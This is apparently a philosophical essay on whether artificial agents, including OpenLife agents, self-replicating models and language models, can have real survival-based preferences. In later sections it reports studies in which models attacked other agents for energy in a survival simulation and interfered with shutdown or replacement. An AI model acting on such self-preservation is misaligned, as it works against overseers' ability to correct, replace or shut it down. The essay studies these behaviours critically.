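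These agents had preferences about finding food or water on a square, but none about their own bodies, oxygen or death. The researchers measured survival but didn't make it a goal for the agents. If the scores were rewritten to make bare ground the most attractive option, the program would run as before. An agent that started with full reserves and never ate or drank would then die in about ten steps. In separate trials, the basic forager survived no longer than this on 51 of the 72 further layouts.

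Therefore, with lethal limits, unlike in the nine-square grid, some preferences keep the forager going and others don't, and editing the preferences doesn't change which ones do. The forager's activity-dependence is also high. With both changes it lasts about 113 steps, roughly eleven times as long as it would if it did nothing.

### Paying to stay awake

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, applied the idea outside simulated worlds. They ran six agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and gave them lasting memories, internet access and ways to receive money. Each agent paid for its calls to the language model from a budget, and the researchers counted an empty budget as death. The agents had no assigned task, but they could save money, for example by waking less often, or try to earn some.

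None of the agents earned enough to live on. The starting balance was $600, and after about six weeks the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day to keep the agents going. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent named sami had compiled and published. This was the first money any of the agents had earned independently.

Masumori and colleagues say that the agents don't yet sustain themselves. They attribute this partly to phone checks and puzzles designed to keep out bots, which make it hard for a program to earn enough money online to keep running. They also found that a language model that is good at solving problems it is given is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to survive.

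The forager gets hungrier at every step whatever it does, but an OpenLife agent spends money only when it is active. An agent with no income would last longest by never waking up, much as a bacterial spore survives by staying dormant. Early in the experiment, sami woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval.

In another way, OpenLife is closer to life than the grid is. The forager's food doesn't power the computer that the forager runs on. An OpenLife agent needs money to pay for its computation, so one that earned enough would be obtaining what kept it running, as an animal does by eating. But running out of money needn't destroy the agent, because its memories and its written description of itself are files, and anyone willing to pay could start it again. In Nave's terms, it depends on its activity to keep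 operating but not to keep existing.

### Who decides what counts as death

In each of these experiments, the researchers set the conditions under which an agent died. Grimbly and colleagues chose the limits on hunger, thirst and oxygen. Khan and Lowe's agent could change its target energy level, but not the level at which it died. Khan and Lowe also discarded any run in which food or a friend appeared fewer than twice in the first 50 steps, which excluded the worst famines from the results.

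OpenLife is a mixed case. The companies that provide some of the language models set real prices for using them, but Masumori and colleagues chose the starting balance and changed the terms when the agents couldn't support themselves. They also supplied some of the agents' interest in surviving, by removing an original instruction not to pursue self-preservation and describing the agents as artificial life instead. Unprompted activity then rose steeply, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate what emerged by itself from the effect of the new description.

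Rabbits differ from simulated agents in that nobody decided that cold would kill them. Natural selection could shape their tolerance for cold only because rabbits were already dying of it.

Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, distinguishes constitutive from stipulated conditions by what a system depends on, not by who set the conditions. A condition is constitutive if the system must maintain it to keep operating. An ordinary thermostat has nothing at stake, because it keeps working even if the room gets too cold. In Page's view, such a machine can at best simulate the evaluations that an organism makes. Training a machine to conform to human preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the standard still comes from outside the machine.

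Suppose an engineer rewires the thermostat so that it loses power whenever the room is colder than 18 °C or warmer than 22 °C. It now has to control the temperature to keep operating, so it seems to meet Page's condition. But the engineer chose those limits and could change them to 15 and 19 °C. A system can therefore depend on limits that somebody stipulated, and the forager does too. Page's test correctly excludes the ordinary thermostat, but it doesn't distinguish the rewired one from a bacterium.

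### Habits as a source of goals

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese look for goals that a machine could have without a metabolism. They think enactivism explains why things matter to an agent, while the free energy principle supplies the mathematics for modelling this. They suggest building robots that form habits. A habit such as drinking coffee every morning is sustained by repetition and would fade if the person stopped. It needn't help the person survive, and some habits, such as smoking, make survival less likely. A robot with habits could evaluate situations by whether they let it keep up those habits.

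They also propose that minimising expected free energy could be an *intrinsic norm* for such an agent, a standard that comes from the agent itself. Their main example is a simulated bacterium that either swims straight ahead or tumbles to face a new direction. It tumbles when it has more to learn from doing so, and swims ahead when it expects this to bring it closer to food. Falling free energy is a sign that it is doing well. But the programmers had given it the preference for food, so the norm governed only how it pursued that goal.

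Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese acknowledge that a simulated bacterium exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings, so it may only model an autonomous system rather than be one. They also report a 2019 objection by Froese and Shigeru Taguchi that a simulated agent, unlike an organism, doesn't depend on its own actions to exist, and that meaning can't affect those actions in a fully deterministic simulation. The point about existence is stronger, because if determinism stopped meaning from affecting actions, it would do so for animals in a deterministic universe too.

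Habits may be a better basis for goals than the simulated bacterium suggests. If a program weakens the connections it doesn't use, its habits really do fade without repetition. But the agent would still exist after losing a habit, as a person does after giving up coffee.

### Simulating an organism and being one

In *Artificial consciousness*, Wiese (2024) asks whether a computer that carried out the same computations as a conscious organism would also be conscious. He and Friston had explored the idea in 2021 that certain computations accompany consciousness in living organisms and partly explain it. He doesn't assume those computations would be enough in a machine, so he considers several further conditions that living organisms meet and most computers don't. Two of these conditions bear on preferences.

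The *causal-flow condition* concerns how the parts of a system affect one another. The inside of a cell acts directly on the membrane, which acts directly on the cell's surroundings. An ordinary computer simulating the cell stores numbers representing all three in memory. Its processor reads them, calculates the new values and writes those back. The stored numbers don't act directly on one another, so the computer's pattern of causes doesn't match the cell's.

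To meet the *existential condition*, a system has to keep itself in existence partly through its own computations. According to Wiese, virtual agents don't meet it. They may do things that help them last in their virtual world, but the computer they run on would exist whether or not they did.

Wiese thinks the existential condition may be too demanding as a requirement for consciousness, and finds the causal-flow condition more plausible. For preferences, the existential condition seems more important. Some computers calculate within their memory and might meet the causal-flow condition, but if the nine-square grid ran on one, its agents would still head for a corner that a programmer had typed in. A robot that found its own energy and rebuilt its own parts would have a great deal to lose, even if an ordinary processor controlled it.

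### Whether a simulated death can be a real one

Wiese applies the existential condition to the computer, but one might argue that the agent is the simulated forager, which only runs on the computer. He himself notes that simulating something sometimes produces a real instance of it and sometimes doesn't. Two virtual players in a simulated game of chess are really playing chess, but a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone outside the computer wet.

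Death could be more like checkmate than like rain, which makes nothing wet when it is simulated. Checkmate ends a game even though it destroys no physical object and people invented the rules. When a bacterium dies, its atoms also survive, but they are no longer organised as they were. So we can't dismiss a simulated death just because nothing physical disappears.

It's less clear what ends when the forager dies. Each run in the experiment had 20 episodes, so after a death the program began the next one. If the forager is the program, it can survive 20 deaths. If it is only what exists during a single episode, it ceases to exist when it dies and has to eat and drink to avoid this.

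Even on the second view, the limits don't seem to be part of what the forager is. If someone deleted the rule that ends the episode, the forager could keep moving, learning and planning with its food reserves at zero, because those reserves don't fuel anything it does. A starving rabbit stops moving because its cells run out of fuel, not because of a separate rule that could be deleted.

A simulated thing can end without a rule that specifies when it should. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is either live or dead. A live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Under these rules, a pattern of five live cells called a *glider* re-forms itself one square further along a diagonal every four steps. In 2004 Randall Beer used the glider to study what it means for a system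 to produce itself. None of Conway's rules is specific to gliders. A glider ends when a collision breaks up its pattern, which happens under the same rules that had kept re-forming it.

| System | What ends it | Does this follow from how it works? | Does it obtain what it runs on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | A need passes its limit | No, a separate rule ends the episode | No |
| OpenLife agent | Its budget runs out | Partly, since computation costs money | It could in principle, but has earned very little |
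| Glider | A collision breaks up its pattern | Yes | No |
| Feeding bacterium | Its parts decay faster than it replaces them | Yes | Yes |

The forager regulates itself to stay within limits that someone added. A glider's limits are constitutive, because it ceases to exist when its pattern breaks up, but it does nothing to prevent that. A simulated creature that steered away from whatever would break up its pattern would have a good claim to constitutive preferences, because nobody would have written its goals, even though someone wrote the rules of its world.

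One could object that the creature would still run on electricity it did nothing to obtain. A defender could reply that the creature would have to find whatever counted as energy in its own world, and that a bacterium doesn't supply the laws of physics either. Wiese discusses a similar reply, that a simulated storm might make simulated people wet. He thinks this reply works less well for consciousness, because whether something is conscious shouldn't depend on whether we look at it from inside or outside the simulation. But whether a simulated creature lasts because of what it does is a fact about how the program runs, which is the same from inside and outside. So the creature could have constitutive preferences even if it felt nothing.

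Its death would still be easy to undo, because anyone with a saved copy could restart it. Wiese mentions a kind of computing that would prevent this, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed and calls *mortal computation*. Each machine learns settings that work only on that machine, so what it has learned "dies with the hardware". Hinton recommends this mainly because it could use far less energy. A creature running on such a machine could die permanently, though it might still depend on people to keep the machine working.

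## Language models and other systems that people keep in existence, 2022 to 2026

Today's language models are at the opposite extreme from Hinton's mortal machines. Training sets a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. After that, the weights are stored unchanged on disks that people power, cool and replace.

A language model does nothing to preserve its weights. They might have a 99.9% chance of surviving the month, but that chance is the same whether or not anyone uses the model, so the model's activity-dependence is 0. A pebble's is also 0, but a pebble, unlike the weights, lasts without anyone maintaining it.

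### Computation that outlives its hardware

Ordinary computing keeps software separate from hardware, so the same weights work on any suitable machine. In 2022 Hinton called the knowledge in such weights immortal because it "does not die when the hardware dies" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). A mortal machine's knowledge can't be moved to another machine because it relies on irregularities in the first machine's wiring.

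People can still lose an immortal program, but unlike with an animal, they can make this very unlikely by keeping several copies. If they keep three, and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing all three that year is 0.1%.

In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) connect Hinton's idea with the free energy principle. Like Hinton, they expect mortal machines to save energy, because moving data between a computer's memory and its processor can take nearly 100 times as much power as the calculation. They also think general intelligence may require machines whose behaviour comes from a need to persist.

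By their definition, a mortal computer has a physical boundary and structure that its software can't run without. It has characteristic states that help it persist, and it treats these as firm expectations. It infers, learns and changes its structure by lowering free energy. Its designers develop the hardware and software together. The most advanced mortal computers would also repair and copy themselves, but the basic definition doesn't require this.

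Ororbia and Friston count Ashby's homeostat as a mortal computer. Another of their examples is a device that the cybernetician Gordon Pask built in the 1950s by passing current through an acidic metal solution. Iron threads grew between the electrodes, and any thread that stopped carrying current dissolved. The threads' continued existence depended on their own activity far more than a language model's does, although Pask supplied the current.

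Being mortal in Hinton's sense isn't enough to give a machine constitutive preferences. A fresco can't be moved to another wall the way a file can be moved to another disk, and it is lost if its wall collapses, but it does nothing to hold the wall up. Ororbia and Friston take the usual approach of deriving a mortal computer's preferred states from its steady state. The earlier difficulty remains, because a state can be typical of a system and still harm it. If engineers choose the characteristic states, they also choose the preferences, though the material may set some limits, such as the temperature at which a chip fails.

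### Low surprisal with nothing at stake

A language model's initial training reduces surprisal, so language models might seem ideal for an argument about surprisal. Suppose a model is given "Elephants don't play" and assigns "chess" a probability of 0.05 as the next word. If the next word is "chess", its surprisal is 3.00 nats. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability, perhaps to 0.60, which lowers the surprisal to 0.51 nats. Training repeats this process over a vast amount of text.

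But this is the surprisal of text that people wrote. An animal's model is supposed to give high probability to the states the animal must be in to stay alive. A language model assigns probabilities to words, and it is not harmed by a sentence to which it gives a very low probability.

A language model usually samples each word roughly according to its own probabilities, so most of what it produces has a high probability under the model. It can even get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next more likely. This is similar to staying in a dark room, where little is surprising. A person who did that would eventually starve, but the model could repeat itself until someone stopped it without any change to its weights.

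### What the self would be

To judge whether a language model keeps itself in existence, one first has to say what "itself" refers to. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) find this hard to settle. It could be the input as it passes through the network, or the fixed set of operations that transforms the input. The hardware works the same way whatever it computes, and is unaffected if it computes nothing.

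People who talk about a model's survival usually have one of four things in mind.

| Candidate | What would end it | Does its own activity prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Loss of every copy | No |
| A running instance | The task finishes or someone stops it | Only while it runs |
| The character the model presents | No model presents it any more | A little, within a conversation |
| A line of successive models | Developers stop making successors | Indirectly, if its usefulness persuades them to continue |

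A running instance is a single conversation or task. Each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the activity helps sustain itself, much as a flame does. But an instance normally ends its own reply by producing a marker that the reply is complete. Anyone who has saved the text can continue the conversation years later.

The character is the name, manner and apparent values that users encounter. One set of weights can produce many characters, and developers can train a new model to have much the same character as the old one. Within a conversation, a character partly maintains itself, because text written in one voice makes more text in that voice likely to follow. Outside the conversation, it depends on people to keep it in existence, as a fictional character such as Sherlock Holmes does.

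Taking durability from the weights, goals from the character and dependence on success from the line of models doesn't show that any one thing has all three. The weights last but don't act, and the instance that does act usually stops without resistance. Success may keep the line going without preserving any particular model in it.

### Life, bodies and feedback

In the 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Part of his case is that living things have "skin in the game" at every level of their biology, because they have to maintain themselves. A cell continually rebuilds its own material and boundary, whereas a car factory makes cars, not itself. Even some of a neuron's apparently spontaneous firing may keep damaging chemicals from building up in it, while a transistor's switching does nothing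 to preserve the transistor.

Seth also says that an organism's goals typically come from within it, while the goals of AI agents are imposed from outside. He suggests that the free energy involved in metabolism and the free energy involved in perception are the same in some physical sense, but acknowledges that people still debate what this means. He grants that his whole case may be wrong, and he doesn't claim that every living thing is conscious or that life must be made of carbon.

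The claim about stakes doesn't depend on the claim about consciousness. A bacterium could have a constitutive preference for sugar without feeling anything. If a future program turned out to be conscious, that alone wouldn't show that it had to act to stay in existence.

Barandiaran and Almendros address goals more directly. They use three conditions for being an autonomous agent, which a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets:

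- **Individuality.** The system produces or sustains itself and distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** What it needs to sustain itself determines what is good or bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of its actions, adjusting its exchanges with its surroundings according to those norms.

They conclude that a language model fails the first two and partly fails the third. Its existence and maintenance depend on people, and it generates no norms or goals of its own. They call it a "library-that-talks".

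A hospital patient also depends on care, so dependence on care is only part of the problem. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that when a nurse moves a patient, the movement may serve the patient's norms without being the patient's action. The nurse serves needs that the patient's body already has, whereas a technician who replaces a failing disk serves the needs of the company and its customers.

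Barandiaran and Almendros's account doesn't require metabolism. They think that a person is also a network of habits that sustain one another, and that goals such as writing a good philosophy paper arise from maintaining such an identity. The account could therefore apply to software agents that keep notes. They compare a basic language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions. An agent that acts on its own notes is affected by its own activity, even though its weights are not. Whether the notes amount to habits that would fade without practice depends on the agent's design.

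In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue that an organism's generative model serves to control the interactions that keep the organism alive, so it must predict how the organism's actions will change what it senses. Most generative AI learns passively from data it did nothing to produce, whereas organisms constantly test their models by intervening in the world. Pezzulo and colleagues consider this testing essential to genuine understanding.

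Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that this difference is one of degree. A language model acts on the world whenever someone publishes its text or carries out a plan it wrote, and some of the effects turn up in the text that developers use to train later models. The main thing it lacks is a fast route from its actions back to its perceptions. Kulveit and colleagues list three ways to shorten the route: training new models on the published output of old ones, training on conversations with users, and updating a model continuously as people use it.

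They predict that closing the loop would make models more agent-like, with the models learning to change the world to fit their predictions. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again has already closed the loop within one task. But the simulated grid agents also saw the results of their moves, and that didn't give them a stake in reaching a corner. If a series of models made the internet easier to predict, one might call predictable text the series' preferred outcome in the technical sense. But the series could continue without that outcome, and a company would still drop a model that predicted everything if it was no use to customers.

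### Language models that reproduce

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, asked whether language models could evolve. The method works as follows.

1. Hintze's software prompts a small model with "Let there be life!" and the model produces a string of computer code.
2. The software runs the code, which builds a new model and trains it on that same string.
3. The new model produces the string when prompted. Any errors it makes are mutations, which its descendants can inherit.

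The first such model had about 1.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 strings were exact copies. Every mutation was fatal because almost any change broke the code, so Hintze added material that could change without breaking it.

In the next experiment, 100 poor copiers shared a fixed computing budget per model. The original model made exact copies 5.5% of the time, but after 16 generations the average was 92%. Nobody scored the models on accuracy, but accurate copiers left more offspring that could reproduce, so their descendants took over the population.

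In an earlier trial, Hintze had chosen parents by how quickly they reproduced. A mutant that barely trained its offspring won 99 of the 100 places in one generation, and the population died out in the next because the offspring couldn't reproduce. Hintze had assigned speed as the standard in that trial. Accurate copying in the budget experiment is closer to a standard that follows from what a line of models must do to last, although Hintze still set the budget and supplied the machinery.

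Hintze also tried letting models pass on their weights directly, with small random changes. Many populations accumulated faults and died out. In twelve, a mutation turned the instruction to alter the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores, so the models copied themselves perfectly and could no longer adapt. If success meant staying in characteristic states, these would be the most successful models in the study.

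For a larger test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. This model generated 2 billion *tokens*, or pieces of text, and trained a new model on them, which took about two days on a rented high-end chip. The new model could pass on the replicating code, but on standard tests its advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's. Qwen3-0.6B was also too small to write the code itself. The smallest model that succeeded had 27 billion parameters.

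Hintze's software runs the models' code and extracts the copies, so someone might object that the models aren't self-sustaining. Hintze replies that no organism makes everything it needs, and that viruses rely on a host's machinery. The comparison with viruses seems right, but the models are still unlike bacteria, which take in sugar and do their own building.

Copying also preserves the lineage rather than its individual members. Producing its string does not make a model any safer. A salmon gains nothing for itself by spawning either, but unlike the model, it has to maintain a body as it swims upriver.

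### Acting as if to survive

Some language models behave as though they have something to lose. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a simulated world where they spent energy at every step and died when it ran out. The instructions included the rules but no goal of survival. In the harshest test, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Either could share energy, or kill the other and take its energy.

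OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", it attacked in 16.7%. The other models varied widely:

- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both descriptions.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half the trials by default and in none as a game.
- GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, never attacked.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared energy in 83.3% of trials by default and in all of them as a game.

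All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's lower rate in the game may mean its aggression reflects a real survival instinct and not strategic play. But the energy rules were the same in both conditions, and only the description changed. A starving rabbit needs food however anyone describes its situation. The result fits better with their other explanation, that models absorb ways of reasoning about survival from human writing. In the later OpenLife experiment, too, agents became much more active after a change in how their instructions described them. The people who wrote the training text had bodies to keep alive. A model can reproduce their reasoning without sharing their needs, and GPT-4o's weights were in no danger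 when its agent ran out of energy.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that they would die soon after stepping on the poison. GPT-4o followed the instruction in every trial with a safe path but in only a third of trials with poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial of both kinds. An agent that refused may have been avoiding death, or may have predicted that it would die before it got the treasure.

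In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) reports that researchers have also found models interfering with attempts to shut them down or replace them, mostly in scenarios designed to provoke this. Chin adds that newer Claude models have almost stopped doing so in one of the tests.

### Which explains which

Chin attributes such behaviour to goals rather than to a drive to survive. The argument goes back to 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to avoid being switched off during a game.

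According to the constitutive argument, an animal prefers warmth because warmth is part of how it goes on existing, so its persistence explains its preference. The explanation is reversed for the chess program, which stays on because it prefers to win, a preference its builders gave it.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when the task changes. Once the game is over, the chess program has no reason to stay on. If its task were to free up the computer's memory, it might have a reason to switch itself off. A rabbit's need for food doesn't end when it completes a task. Both explanations can also be true at once, as when a climber turns back because she is afraid of dying and because her children need her.

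Ororbia and Friston write in their main text that an agent's behaviour stems from a "primal impetus to preserve its identity". In a footnote they add that, strictly speaking, the free energy principle inverts this. If something lasts long enough with a Markov blanket, one can describe it as acting for the sake of its characteristic states. The constitutive claim needs the causal explanation in the main text. The footnote only gives a way of describing behaviour, which would apply just as well to a disk full of weights, if the disk met those conditions.

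### Being kept and earning a living

A language model's persistence might still come to explain its preferences in two ways. One is that people keep the models they find useful. Developers produce many versions, drop most of them and base new ones on those that do well, which resembles natural selection. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model that had killed for energy in a simulation, from its chatbot. It restored the model for paying subscribers within days because users who liked talking to it complained.

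If a useful model has a 90% chance of still being available in a year, but would have only a 5% chance if it stopped giving answers, its activity-dependence as a service is the difference, 0.85. That is high, but a recipe could also score high, because people stop using it if it stops producing good cakes. A thing that is useful to others can have a function, and can therefore work badly, without having a stake in working well.

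A defender could argue that a preference can be real even if people selected for it. People bred dogs to be friendly, and a dog's friendliness is now its own. But a dog also has a body that it keeps alive, and its need for food doesn't come from its friendliness. If selection by users gives models preferences, they are most likely preferences for whatever users reward, and these could be real without defining what the models are.

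This route leads to operational dependence, because people keep running a service only if it satisfies them. The weights depend less on success, because a company can archive a model that nobody uses. If the company deleted every unpopular model, the weights would depend on success for their existence. But someone would have made that rule and could repeal it, just as the engineer could change the limits on the rewired thermostat.

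The other route is for an agent to earn enough to pay for its own computing. OpenLife's agents fell far short of this, but a more capable agent might do it by selling software or advice. Like them, it would still have only operational dependence, because its files would survive bankruptcy.

The agent would reach existential dependence only if no copy of it could outlast its failure. It might run on a machine whose learned settings faded unless the agent kept paying for power and repairs. But a prudent agent would make backups if it could, and each backup would make its existence depend less on what it earned. Hinton's mortal computation would prevent this, because the learned settings would work only on the hardware that learned them.

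Even then, technicians would be doing the repairs, so the agent would lack constraint closure. Buying help doesn't in itself rule out constraint closure. People with diabetes buy insulin, but their cells use it to maintain a body that largely rebuilds itself, whereas the agent would leave nearly all its rebuilding to others. It would come much closer to constraint closure if it ran the factories that made its chips and the robots that installed them, and if those factories and robots also made one another's replacement parts.
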